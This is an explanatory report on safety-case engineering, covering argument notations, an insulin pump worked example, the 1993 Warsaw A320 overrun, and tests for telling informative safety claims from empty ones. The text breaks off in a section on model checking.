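# What makes a safety case claim informative about which safeguards a system needs

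## What a safety case is and how it is built up

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system can be a chemical plant, railway signalling scheme, aircraft, medical device or piece of software. Its developer or operator writes the case, and someone else, usually a regulator, reads it before the system goes into service. In Britain, new defence, nuclear power and rail systems need a safety case for approval.

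A safety case consists largely of claims, which are statements that can be true or false and that the case is meant to support. The most general one, the top-level claim, is usually just that the system is acceptably safe, so it can look like a repetition of the goal. A claim that only repeats the goal is empty, because it gives no further way to tell an adequate design from an inadequate one. Designers need more than this to choose safeguards, which are the features, limits and procedures that prevent a hazard or reduce its harm. An informative claim, taken with its stated assumptions, lets a reader tell from a design which safeguards are missing.

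*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003), from the University of York, gives a widely used definition of a safety case as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is "acceptably safe" in "a particular context". The definition says "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety. It specifies a context because almost anything is dangerous if people misuse it. Kelly's example is a house-brick, which nobody could call safe or unsafe without knowing what people will do with it.

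### From rules to goals

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces the idea of a safety case to three British disasters: the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the factory explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. These led to the recommendation that operators should argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins date the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, but its conceptual basis only to the 1990s.

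Before the change, regulators mostly prescribed construction codes and standards, and operators claimed safety by complying with them. Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash exposed a gap in this approach. In Kelly's reading, the companies had some knowledge of safety and some standards, but their designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. The regulations that followed set goals and left operators to show that their systems met them.

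Prescription has another weakness, which Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, attributes to its origin in past accidents. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, covering security and other properties as well as safety.) A code based on past failures works well for buildings, which resemble earlier buildings, but less well for a new kind of system that can fail in new ways. Rushby's main example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software safe. He thinks the committee that wrote the objectives nevertheless developed a sound argument for them in its deliberations. Kelly similarly argues that prescriptive rules in general express somebody else's safety argument without including the reasoning.

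The two approaches differ mainly in who has to supply the detail, and less in whether an argument exists. An engineer following a code can look up what to build, while an operator given a goal has to work that out and defend the answer. An operator who doesn't work out the detail has produced little more than paperwork. It is not settled whether replacing codes with goals was an improvement. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for their value poor. They describe the published success stories from big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes, and they take seriously the rival view that the same effort would do more good if spent on strict standards for each industry.

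### Two ways of drawing the argument

Kelly reviewed a number of real safety cases and found that they often contained plenty of evidence but little explanation of how it bore on safety. The evidence sometimes ran to hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it), but the reader had to guess at the argument. Two graphical notations are meant to prevent this by showing the argument as a diagram.

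Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, comes from the consultancy Adelard and has three basic elements. A claim states a property of the system. Evidence is information such as a test result, an analysis or an expert's opinion. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of lower claims, is enough to justify the claim above. Rushby notes that CAE emphasizes this explanation, so the text of a single step can be long.

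A common step in CAE splits a claim into parts. To argue that an element of an aircraft is safe, an engineer might argue that it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The step is valid only if the aircraft has no other modes, and CAE treats this assumption as part of the step. Some assumptions, called domain assumptions, concern the world outside the system, such as how hard it rains or how a nurse holds a device. They cause a good deal of trouble because no test of the system alone can confirm them.

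Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, comes from York and has more kinds of element:

- A goal is a claim. Goals break down into sub-goals.
- A strategy explains how the sub-goals support the goal above them.
- Context fixes what the words in a goal or strategy refer to, often by pointing to a document.
- An assumption states something that the argument takes as true, and a justification gives the reason for a choice such as the strategy.
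- A solution points to the evidence at the bottom.

Kelly illustrates GSN with the control system of an industrial press. The top goal is that the control logic is free of faults. One strategy is to show that the logic meets every safety requirement, and another is to show that it is free of every software hazard the engineers have identified. A lower sub-goal is that once the press has passed its point of no return, it can close unintentionally only if a component fails. This is narrow enough for a fault tree and a set of tests aimed at the hazard to support it directly.

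Visually, the two notations differ mostly in the shapes of their boxes and the direction of their arrows. Rushby criticizes both for not defining some elements precisely. When he wrote, GSN users were still debating what a context box means, so the person who writes a claim and the person who relies on it elsewhere in a large case may understand it differently.

Safety arguments in either notation are inductive, so the evidence makes the claim more credible but doesn't prove it. There can always be defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Hawkins separates defeaters that deny the conclusion from those that attack the reasoning. Suppose a team claims to have identified all threats because it held a structured brainstorm. A threat missing from its list would deny the conclusion, while the objection that brainstorming is a poor method would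 remove the reason for believing the conclusion, even though it could still be true.

### An insulin pump, from the top down

Hawkins works through the first levels of a safety case for a pump that delivers controlled doses of insulin. The top-level claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and three context elements define its terms. "Infusion pump" means the pump described in the design document. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, following a named guidance document. "Routine use" means use as described in the user's guide and the treatment guidelines.

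The strategy is to take the hazards one at a time. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. The pump's hazard log has three entries: blood sugar below the safe minimum (hypoglycaemia), blood sugar above the safe maximum (hyperglycaemia) and infection. Each hazard gets its own claim that its risk "is adequately addressed".

Hawkins then looks for defeaters before going any deeper. Somebody might modify the pump, hospital staff might use it in unplanned ways, or the hazard log might be incomplete. The log is in fact incomplete, because it omits the allergic reactions that materials in earlier pumps caused. To address modification, the developers provide tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. To address unplanned use, they call for training and independent audits of how people use the pump. They also add allergic reactions to the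 log, give them their own claim, and set up a way for users to report new hazards.

Those are the only concrete measures in the example, and they came from asking whether the context ("the pump in the design document" and "routine use") would stay true in a hospital. Even a very general claim can lead to safeguards in this way if somebody has written down its assumptions. The claims about hypoglycaemia and hyperglycaemia led to none of the measures and remain undeveloped. An engineer who reads them learns which outcomes to prevent but not how to prevent them.

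### From a hazard to particular safeguards

Hypoglycaemia is a condition of the patient. To find something an engineer can change, one has to ask how the pump could cause it. The obvious answer is over-infusion, in which the pump delivers too much insulin. Over-infusion also fits the definition of a hazard better, because it is a state of the system.

The next step is to find out how over-infusion could happen. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), a non-binding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case and lists hazards and causes as a starting point. A valve may break, or the pump may sit so far above the patient that gravity pulls the drug through. The mechanism may drift out of calibration, or the user may enter the wrong settings. The software may also read one press of a key as several, a fault called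 "key bounce", so that a rate of 10 millilitres an hour becomes 100.

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly use key bounce in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* to explain the first of their "4+1" principles, which they drew from the software safety standards of several industries. This principle requires engineers to define software safety requirements that address the ways software can contribute to the system's hazards. A safety requirement is a condition that the system must meet so that a hazard does not arise or its risk stays acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues want these conditions to be concrete and verifiable. "The software shall work correctly" is also a requirement, but it doesn't mention key bounce, and a team could satisfy its own specification in full without ever having considered it. Kelly's lecture slides on the same principles, *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*,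 give "Control System Fails" as an example of a failure description too vague to be useful.

Regulators had good reason to ask for this kind of detail about pumps. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports 87 pump recalls from 2005 through 2009. Over the same years, FDA received more than 56,000 reports of problems with pumps. About 1% of these reports concerned deaths, and 34% concerned serious injuries. FDA traced some of the problems to software defects.

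The table shows how an engineer might argue from the hazard of over-infusion down to its causes, requirements and tests. The causes are from FDA's lists. The requirements and tests are illustrations, and a real case would give numbers where the table has "stated".

| Cause of over-infusion | Safety requirement | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key bounce turns one press into several | One press enters one digit | A filter that ignores repeat signals for a few milliseconds after a press | Tests on new and worn keypads that compare presses with digits entered |
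| The user enters too high a rate | The pump refuses any rate above the stated maximum for the drug | A hard limit in the pump's drug library | Attempts to enter values above each limit, and trials with real users |
| The mechanism is out of calibration and runs fast | The pump stops and sounds an alarm within a stated time if the flow exceeds the set rate by a stated margin | A flow checker separate from the pump's controller, with an automatic stop | Tests that force the motor to run fast and time the stop |
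| The pump sits well above the patient and gravity drives the flow | No insulin flows unless the pump is driving it, up to a stated height | A valve that blocks free flow | Bench tests at that height, with the motor off |

Several of these safeguards have counterparts in Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020), a set of mock requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers. The requirements include a hard limit in the drug library, a maximum safe dose, an over-flow alarm, a flow rate checker and a stop on failure. Some of the chain is common to all pumps. The University of Pennsylvania hosts a "generic infusion pump" project, which began with FDA researchers and sets out hazards, causes and control measures without reference to particular hardware. FDA still expects every newly developed device to have its own safety case because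 the hazards depend on the design.

If a pump had no key filter, dose limit, flow checker or valve, an engineer who read only the claim that the pump is adequately safe could not tell that anything was missing, unless the guidance document behind "adequately safe" happened to contain specific limits. The claim that the risk of over-infusion is adequately addressed helps a little, because it implies that something must restrain delivery, but the engineer would need experience of pump design to work out the rest. The requirements in the second column are the first level of the argument from which an engineer could tell what is missing without that experience. For example, ten minutes of testing the keypad could show that one press sometimes enters two digits, which fails the requirement. The engineer could then fix the fault in hardware or software, and the safeguard column records that choice.

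Three of the remaining principles apply to the finished chain. The requirements must be satisfied, and the evidence column is there to show that they are. Engineers must also look for hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. For example, the automatic stop in the third row protects against over-infusion, but a false trigger cuts off the patient's insulin and leads towards hyperglycaemia, another entry in the same hazard log. The last principle, the "+1", applies to all the others and says that confidence should be proportional to how much the software contributes to the risk. Hawkins and colleagues cite the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the two can fail independently, the computerised system needs less assurance than it would alone. An independent flow checker could similarly reduce the assurance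 needed for the pump's main software.

### How a good requirement can lose its meaning

The second principle is that as engineers break a requirement down, each more detailed version must keep the intent of the one above. These more specific requirements, which engineers work out once part of the design is known, are called derived requirements.

Hawkins and colleagues explain the principle with an accident. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, failed to slow down in time and hit an earth embankment beyond the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft had wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers (wing panels that help to slow it). Deploying the spoilers or reversers in flight can be catastrophic, so the high-level requirement, which nobody disputes, was that they deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground.

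But software cannot directly observe whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the designers had to rely on sensors. In simplified form, their rule let the spoilers deploy only if each of the two main landing gears carried more than 12 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed the weight on both gears. The pilots had banked the aircraft to the right to allow for a crosswind, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind, so the aircraft touched down on one gear. Its wheels slid on the standing water without spinning up. Neither condition for the spoilers was met, and the pilots had no manual override. In Kelly's approximate reconstruction, the aircraft touched down at about 170 knots and ran for some 12 seconds and 950 metres before any braking began.

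Every system involved worked to its specification. The domain assumption that an aircraft on a runway has its weight on both gears or its wheels spinning was wrong in this case, though it is nearly always true. The software would have passed tests against the detailed requirements, because the error lay between those requirements and the higher-level requirement they came from. In 2015, Rushby reported that investigators had traced no serious commercial aircraft incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems that software implements.

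The pump's requirements can go wrong in the same way. The requirement "No insulin flows unless the pump is driving it, up to a stated height" meets the goal of preventing over-infusion only if patients never hang the pump above that height. FDA recommends a traceability analysis, which checks that every hazardous situation has at least one control and that somebody has verified each control. This analysis would find a missing valve but not a height limit that is too low. Kelly warns against treating a link between two requirements as proof that the link is sound.

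Hawkins and colleagues argue that the top-level requirement cannot, in practice, contain all the detail from the start. Designers make decisions throughout development, and each decision leads to more detailed requirements that nobody can know until it has been made. For example, nobody could have questioned the 12-tonne threshold before the designers decided to detect the ground by weight and wheel speed, because the threshold did not yet exist.

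## Does "a safe system must not cause harm" constrain a design?

Designers can't write detailed requirements at the start of a project, so they begin with a general statement, such as "a safe system must not cause harm". This sentence can either define the word "safe" or describe a system, and the wording alone doesn't show which it does.

### A definition or a claim

If "a safe system must not cause harm" is a definition, it means that people won't call a system safe if it causes harm. The sentence is then true of every system, including the most dangerous. A pump that kills a patient doesn't refute it, because people stop calling that pump safe. The definition therefore excludes no design. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a paper on how engineers work out what a system has to do, van Lamsweerde holds that definitions don't even have a truth value. One can ask whether a definition is accurate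 or complete, but it makes no sense to ask whether a system satisfies it.

It is easy to mistake a definition for a statement of fact. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a warehouse whose managers may define the "expected stock" as everything delivered minus everything issued. This definition holds even if thieves empty the building. The sentence "the actual stock equals everything delivered minus everything issued" looks almost the same, but one theft makes it false. Jackson treats defined terms as abbreviations, which a reader can always replace with the words they stand for. If "safe" is defined as "does not cause harm", then "a safe system must not cause harm" becomes "a system that does not cause harm must not cause harm".

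Applied to one system, the sentence becomes a claim that can be false, such as "this train will not cause harm", and it rules out every design that will hurt somebody. However, it classifies designs by their outcomes and does not identify the features an engineer should look for when comparing two drawings. The engineer may not know for certain that a design is ruled out until it injures someone.

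Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, helps to explain why the claim mentions no features. He defines a requirement as a feature that a design must have in order to achieve a goal. Suppose that exactly *n* designs would achieve goal *g*, and that their sets of features are F₁ to Fₙ. The requirements are the features that all of them share:

R_g = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

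If the designs that meet a goal have no features in common, the goal has no requirements. Ralph imagines a company that wants to protect its network from malware and specifies a sophisticated antivirus system, until someone asks why it doesn't switch to an operating system with fewer viruses. The company's "requirements" were features of one solution. A system can avoid harm in so many ways that safe designs will have few features, if any, in common.

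### A train that never moves

An article in Electronic Design on dependable software mentions a train that never crashes because it never moves. This train needs no brakes, signals or door locks to avoid causing harm. If we include it among Ralph's designs, no safeguard can be common to them all.

A ban on harm constrains a design only when combined with a statement of what the system must do. "Carry passengers between stations and injure nobody" rules out a train that never moves, and every remaining design needs some way of stopping. The statement of what the system must do matters less where people depend on the system, because an insulin pump that never delivers insulin harms its patient. Where nobody depends on the system, designers can always get closer to "no harm" by making it do less.

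### Goals and requirements

"No harm" would be a goal rather than a requirement under the definitions in Firesmith's 2006 Software Engineering Institute tutorial, *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*. A goal is something stakeholders want, and it may be impossible to achieve or check. One of his examples is "The system will never kill or injure its users," which a single injury would refute but no length of service without injuries could prove. A requirement is mandatory, so it has to be feasible and verifiable. Firesmith considers it a major problem that people write safety goals as if they were verifiable requirements.

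He objects to "The system shall be safe" because developers have to guess what the author meant. He asks, "How safe?" and "Safe in what way?"

Answering "how safe?" takes a threshold, and industries set thresholds differently. Electronic Design describes three methods:

- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practical") requires developers to remove every unacceptable risk, and to remove tolerable ones if the cost and time are justified.
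- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that the total risk be no higher than in comparable existing systems.
- MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) limits the risk to a tenth of people's natural death rate, which is about 0.0002 a year for people in their mid-twenties in western countries.

The same train could pass under one method and fail under another, so the word "safe" doesn't set a definite standard until someone names the method.

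Firesmith distinguishes sixteen kinds of safety requirement by combining four things engineers may want to control (harm, accidents and near misses, hazards, and risk) with four things they can do about each (prevent it, detect it, react to it or adapt because of it). Different kinds lead to different equipment. To prevent a fire, an engineer might choose a flame-retardant hydraulic fluid, while a requirement to detect one calls for a smoke sensor.

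Firesmith's worked example requires that, under normal operating conditions, a subway train move with a door open no more than once in 10,000 trips on average. The condition, "normal operating", excludes maintenance and fires. The criterion, moving with a door open, requires definitions of "move", "door" and "open". Firesmith says that requirements often lack a threshold, here once in 10,000 trips, although architects need it to judge a design and testers need it to know when to stop. If trips are independent, testers would need about 30,000 without such an event to be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit.

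Even a requirement that a train must not move with a door open doesn't specify a safeguard. The designers could use an interlock that cuts the power while a door is open, or some other mechanism. Firesmith counts a safeguard as a requirement only if somebody has deliberately mandated it, as in a rule that the gap between platform and train be at most 25 millimetres. The door requirement still points engineers to anything that could let the train move with a door open.

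### From the world to the machine

The door requirement is about trains and doors, but the software that controls them deals only in signals. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out in the 1990s how to connect the two. Their account uses three kinds of statement:

- R, the requirement, states what people want to be true in the world.
- S, the specification, states what the machine must do. It can mention only things that the machine shares with the world, such as a sensor reading or a command to a motor.
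- W, the domain assumptions, states what is true of the world whatever the machine does.

The specification is adequate if

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone can deduce R from W and S without knowing anything more about the world. (Jackson writes E, for "environment", instead of W.) He insists that this is stronger than the statement "if W and S are true, then R is true", which might hold only because of some fact that nobody wrote down, such as that it never rains where the system operates. Entailment requires W to state that fact, so somebody can question it.

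Van Lamsweerde illustrates the difference between a requirement (R) and a specification (S) with an automatic handbrake. Drivers want the brake to release when they set off. The software can't observe what a driver wants, so its specification is to release the brake when the engine speed rises. This works if the engine speed rises only when the driver wants to go. But it also rises when the air conditioning starts, so a driver who switches that on while on a hill could release the brake, even though the software met its specification.

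The rules for S and W also prevent a trivial derivation of "no harm". S may contain only what the machine can sense or control, which excludes "the machine behaves safely". W may contain only what is true regardless of the machine's behaviour, which excludes "the machine harms nobody". Either statement would imply "no harm" immediately. Without them, anyone deriving "no harm" has to state something about how harm comes about.

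### The Warsaw landing

The A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 shows how such a derivation can be valid and still fail. Its sensors registered weight on a landing gear once the shock absorber had compressed. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the required load as 6,300 kilograms per gear, so the 12 tonnes in the simplified rule is close to the total for both gears.

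For the spoilers, write G for "the aircraft is on the ground", C for "both shock absorbers are compressed" and T for "the wheels on both gears are turning faster than 72 knots". If the crew has selected the spoilers, the argument runs as follows:

- R₁: if the spoilers extend, then G.
- R₂: if G, then the spoilers extend.
- S: the spoilers extend if, and only if, C or T.
- W₁: if C or T, then G.
- W₂: if G, then C or T.

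R₁ follows from S and W₁: if the spoilers extend, then C or T is true, so the aircraft is on the ground. R₂ follows from S and W₂: if the aircraft is on the ground, then C or T is true, so the spoilers extend. At Warsaw, W₁ was true, and the spoilers stayed in during the flight. The reasoning for R₂ was valid, but one premise, W₂, was false for nine seconds. The right gear touched the 2,800-metre runway 770 metres from its start, and the left gear only at 1,525 metres. The spoilers took another two seconds to extend fully. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on.

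Landing on one gear only partly explains why W₂ was false. Leyman (1996), who had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, reconstructed the forces in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, but at 152 knots the wings still carried 51.5 tonnes, which left about 7 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes more than 12 tonnes. Leyman estimates that C would have remained false for about four seconds even with the wings level. T was false because the tyres were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water. Both conditions failed because the aircraft was landing fast on a flooded runway, so the second was a poor backup for the first.

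Whether this was a design error is open to dispute. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that design features of the aircraft had also affected what the crew could do. The pilots had accepted a tailwind well above the limit of 10 knots. Leyman calculates that at the highest speed and tailwind in Lufthansa's manual, with the wings level, both shock absorbers would have compressed and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres. But he finds that the logic worked only up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, while the manual allowed 20. He considers this 3-knot margin too small in gusty wind. He thinks the crew's decisions, the design and the weather were all causes, and that it isn't useful to single one out.

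In terms of W, S and R, the assumptions missing from W₂ matter more than who was to blame. Van Lamsweerde separates assumptions that describe the world from "expectations", which prescribe what people should do and which the machine can't enforce. W₂ depended on both kinds. Written out in full, it would have read: "if the aircraft is on the ground, and the crew has kept to the speed and wind limits, and the tyres grip, then C or T". Anyone reading this could have asked what would happen on a flooded runway.

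Engineers can repair such an argument by choosing a specification that relies on a weaker assumption. The A330 and A340 accept contact on one main gear plus the nose gear. Leyman says this rule would have shortened the stopping distance at Warsaw to 2,510 metres, but that figure in his table also assumes no aquaplaning. With aquaplaning but no delay, the distance in his table is 2,745 metres, just short of the end of the runway. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override. That would help with R₂ but make R₁ somewhat harder to meet, because a pilot who can override the logic on the ground might also do it in the air.

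A similar flaw contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. Jackson explains that the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. As with weight on the wheels, the designers had replaced the fact that mattered with one that was easier to sense. Firesmith cites a British review of 34 control-system incidents, in which inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%. The sample is small, but it suggests that many failures originate before anyone writes code.

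### The defence of general goals

The goal-setting regulations that followed Piper Alpha are general on purpose, because legislators have to write for plants that nobody has designed yet, and the people who design and run a plant know it better than legislators do. A law that prescribed particular safeguards could also hold back better ones. Ralph warns that people explore fewer alternatives when they label a feature of one solution as a requirement.

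*What was Said, What was not Said* (Jahanian, 2025) shows how this division of labour can work under IEC 61511, an industry standard for the automatic safety systems of process plants. The standard is not a law, but it also leaves much of the detail to the people on the project. In Jahanian's scheme, the plant owner starts with the safety functions required by the hazard assessment and how reliable each must be. The supplier then gradually takes over more of the work, and together they complete the requirements in six steps as the design progresses.

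Some requirements are never made specific. One of Jahanian's examples is the requirement to reduce common cause failures, in which a single event disables several components, to "as low as practically possible". He considers the requirement necessary even though nobody can measure it, and he relies on an expert assessor to judge from the design documents whether the engineers have done enough.

General claims can also help reviewers catch omissions. Jahanian notes that if a specification lacks a necessary requirement, neither the design nor the later checks will cover it. In his experience, specifications in the process industry rarely list what a system must *not* do, partly because their writers assume that suppliers already know about the possible faults. "No harm" is the broadest prohibition of this kind. If it is the top claim in a safety case, a reviewer who thinks of an unlisted hazard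 can object that the case is incomplete, even if the system meets every listed requirement.

Defenders of general goals can say that a general top-level claim does no damage if the claims beneath it are specific enough to show which safeguards the system needs. This argument is more convincing for laws than for safety cases. A law has to be general because it must fit systems that don't exist yet, but a finished safety case is written for a known design. The argument also depends on the lower claims being specific, and a reader can't tell from the top-level claim whether there is a careful argument beneath it or none at all.

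### Guidance and sufficiency

A specific claim can guide a design without being sufficient for safety. Suppose the safety case for an infusion pump includes the claim that a clamp pinches the tube shut when the power fails. An engineer can look for the clamp and test it by cutting the power. But the patient could still receive an overdose while the power is on. The claim "a safe system must not cause harm" rules out that overdose and every other harm, but an engineer can't tell from it which safeguards the pump needs.

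Nobody can mark out the full set of harmless designs in advance. Anyone can recognise a design with a working clamp, but many such designs are harmful. Engineers want a set of designs that they can recognise and that contains only harmless ones. A specification S defines such a set if it satisfies W, S ⊢ R, with "no harm" as R, and if W, the assumptions about the world, is true.

Even when W is true, S will also exclude some harmless designs. An A320 with the A330's landing logic would fail the A320's specification, although by Leyman's calculation it would have stopped on the runway at Warsaw. Ralph objects to "conditional requirements", which apply only once designers have made some earlier choice, because accepting them would let almost any design decision count as a requirement. Derived requirements are conditional in this way. His objection is strong early in a project, when designers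 should still be comparing alternatives, but much weaker when a regulator has to decide whether one finished design is safe.

Adding more specific claims doesn't remove the trade-off either. A team could write one claim for the clamp, one for the keypad and one for each other known hazard. To conclude "no harm" from these claims, it must also assume that harm can come only from the hazards on its list. That assumption belongs in W and is nearly as broad as the original claim. In the insulin pump example, it was false until somebody remembered to list allergic reactions.

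## Tests that separate an informative claim from an empty one

A reviewer who suspects that a claim is empty needs a way to check this from the safety case and the design, before the system has hurt anybody. Five tests can help:

- **Exclusion:** name a design that the claim rules out.
- **Transplant:** try the claim in another system's safety case.
- **Removal:** take a safeguard out of the design and see which claim becomes false.
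- **Discriminating evidence:** ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.
- **Requirement quality:** check the claim against published criteria for a good requirement.

The tests for discriminating evidence and requirement quality come from published methods. The exclusion and removal tests adapt ideas from research on software requirements and on checking hardware designs. The transplant test is this report's own formulation.

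Two claims about the insulin pump illustrate the tests. The empty one is "The pump is adequately safe", where no document defines "adequately". The informative one, the free-flow claim for short, is "No insulin flows unless the pump is driving it, up to a stated height above the patient".

### Exclusion

To apply this test, a reviewer describes a design that somebody could build and that would make the claim false, without using "safe", "harm" or a synonym. A pump with a plain tube from the reservoir to the patient and no valve would make the free-flow claim false. Under the same restriction, the reviewer can't describe a design that would make false the claim that the pump is adequately safe. Without the restriction, the reviewer could answer "a pump that poisons people", and the empty claim would pass.

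Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, calls a requirement falsifiable if someone observing the running system could tell that the system had violated it. He calls it satisfiable if they could tell that the system had met it in a particular instance, and vague if it is neither falsifiable nor satisfiable. His examples come from a system for ordering goods, and the pump versions in the table are illustrations.

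| Requirement for ordering goods | Satisfiable? | Falsifiable? | Pump version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two days of an authorized request | Yes | Yes | The alarm sounds within ten seconds of a blockage |
| As soon as possible after a request | No | No | The alarm sounds promptly after a blockage |
| Within two days in 60% of instances | No | No | 99% of doses are within the stated margin |
| Within two days in 60% of instances each month | Yes | Yes | 99% of doses each week are within the stated margin |
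| At some time after a request | Yes | No | The alarm sounds at some time after a blockage |

The claim that an alarm will sound "at some time" is the easiest of these to overlook. The developer can count each alarm as a success and, if an hour passes in silence, say that it hasn't sounded yet.

Chopra thinks the more serious problem with a vague requirement is that engineers can implement it however they like, although they usually complain that they don't know how to implement it. An engineer may decide that "quickly" means two days, when the customer should have decided that. Similarly, a developer who decides what "adequately safe" means has made a decision that belongs to the regulator.

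Chopra's rule seems too strict for rates, which are common in safety requirements. Firesmith's requirement that a train move with a door open at most once in 10,000 trips doesn't specify which trips to count, so by Chopra's reasoning nobody could falsify it. But testers could still reject a train that moved with a door open ten times in 10,000 trips, because a train within the limit would almost never do that. When applying the exclusion test to a rate, a reviewer should ask what test result would lead them to reject the claim.

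In his online essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim argues that verifying a system requires a standard it could fail to meet. For example, manufacturers rate a metal rod for a certain load, time and temperature range, and the rod fails if it bends too far under those conditions. People were calling language models safe without having stated what they would call unsafe, and he considered such claims confused.

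Several readers objected to the title. One pointed out that writing a standard for a rod doesn't change how safe it is in a car. Another observed that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though no standard exists for grizzly bears. Manheim accepted that some things are safe or unsafe whether we know it or not, and offered a new title. It says, in substance, that if nobody can reasonably claim that a system is unsafe in some specific way, nobody can claim that it is safe in that way. This version, which is about claims instead of systems, is the one a reviewer needs. It also doesn't require a formal standard, since Manheim accepts an informal idea of failure if it is concrete enough to check.

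A specific but irrelevant claim can pass the exclusion test. "The pump's casing is blue" rules out every red pump, but the casing's color doesn't affect how the pump delivers insulin. Passing the test shows that a claim distinguishes between designs, but the reviewer still has to ask whether the difference matters to the patient.

### Transplant

This test involves replacing the names of the system and its parts with those of an unrelated system, then reading the result as part of that system's safety case. "The signalling system is adequately safe" fits in a railway's safety case. The free-flow claim doesn't, because a railway signal has no reservoir and no fluid for gravity to pull through it. The claim depends on the fact that the drug in an infusion pump can move while the motor is off.

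Replacing the names matters because names can make an empty claim look specific. In "The pump delivers insulin to people with diabetes in an adequately safe way," only the nouns are specific to the product. The other system should be very different from the first. A claim that also fits the next model of the same pump may still be informative, since similar pumps share many hazards.

Checking whether a claim would also fit other systems' safety cases can wrongly flag an informative claim as empty. "One press enters one digit" fits many safety cases because many machines have keypads, yet it alerts an engineer to key bounce, where one press registers more than once. A claim that fits other safety cases deserves a closer look, but this test alone can't show that it is empty.

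Some safety arguments are meant to be reused for other systems. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They describe two extremes of template: one for a will, where somebody else has done all the thinking and the user only fills in the details, and one in a word processor, where the software handles routine matters and the user does the thinking. They wanted their own templates to serve as scaffolding, so they added long discussions of how to adapt them.

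Bloomfield and colleagues also say that top claims such as "the system is adequately safe" are too vague, or that evidence can't directly support or refute them. They recommend developing such claims into more detailed ones. A top-level claim that would fit other systems is therefore harmless if the claims below it eventually become specific to the system. A reviewer can read down from the top to find where that happens. In the pump example, it happens at the safety requirements. The claim above them, "the risk of this hazard is adequately addressed", fits any system once you change the hazard's name.

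If it never happens, the developer has probably filled in a template without adapting it. According to Rushby, this is a particular danger with the ready-made "patterns" of Goal Structuring Notation, because a pattern covers so much of an argument that it is hard to state every assumption under which it is valid. The guidance instead lists "critical questions" for the user to consider, but the finished diagram need not show whether anyone considered them.

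The transplant test does not catch a claim that is specific but wrong. A height limit copied from another manufacturer's pump could be wrong for the developer's pump, but it would still pass the test because it would be out of place in a railway's safety case.

### Removal

The removal test is to take a safeguard out of the design and check which claims become false. Without the valve, the free-flow claim is false, and anyone can show this by hanging the pump up with the motor off. "The pump is adequately safe" may also be false, but only a reader who already knows about free flow could tell.

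If removing a safeguard makes no claim false, either the claims have a gap or the safeguard is redundant. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi give the same two explanations for the parts of a hardware design that a specification doesn't cover. A redundant part of a hardware design may be removable to simplify it, but engineers often build redundancy into safety-critical systems on purpose.

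Suppose the pump has two valves in a row, and either can stop free flow. Removing one leaves the free-flow claim true, so a reviewer who removes them one at a time might conclude that neither is needed. The reviewer could remove safeguards in pairs, but a system with 40 safeguards has 780 pairs. Adding a claim about the backup is easier: "No insulin flows unless the pump is driving it, even if one valve sticks open." Removing either valve makes this claim false.

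### Requests that nobody makes

Hardware engineers run a stricter version of the removal test by computer. They use a model checker, a program that checks every possible behaviour of a finite model of a system against a specification. If a behaviour violates the specification, the program prints it as a counterexample. Otherwise, most model checkers only report success, and engineers learned to distrust that result.

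The standard example is "every request is eventually granted". In the notation of temporal logic it is

G(request → F grant)

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If nobody ever makes a request, the specification holds, even for a system that is incapable of granting one.

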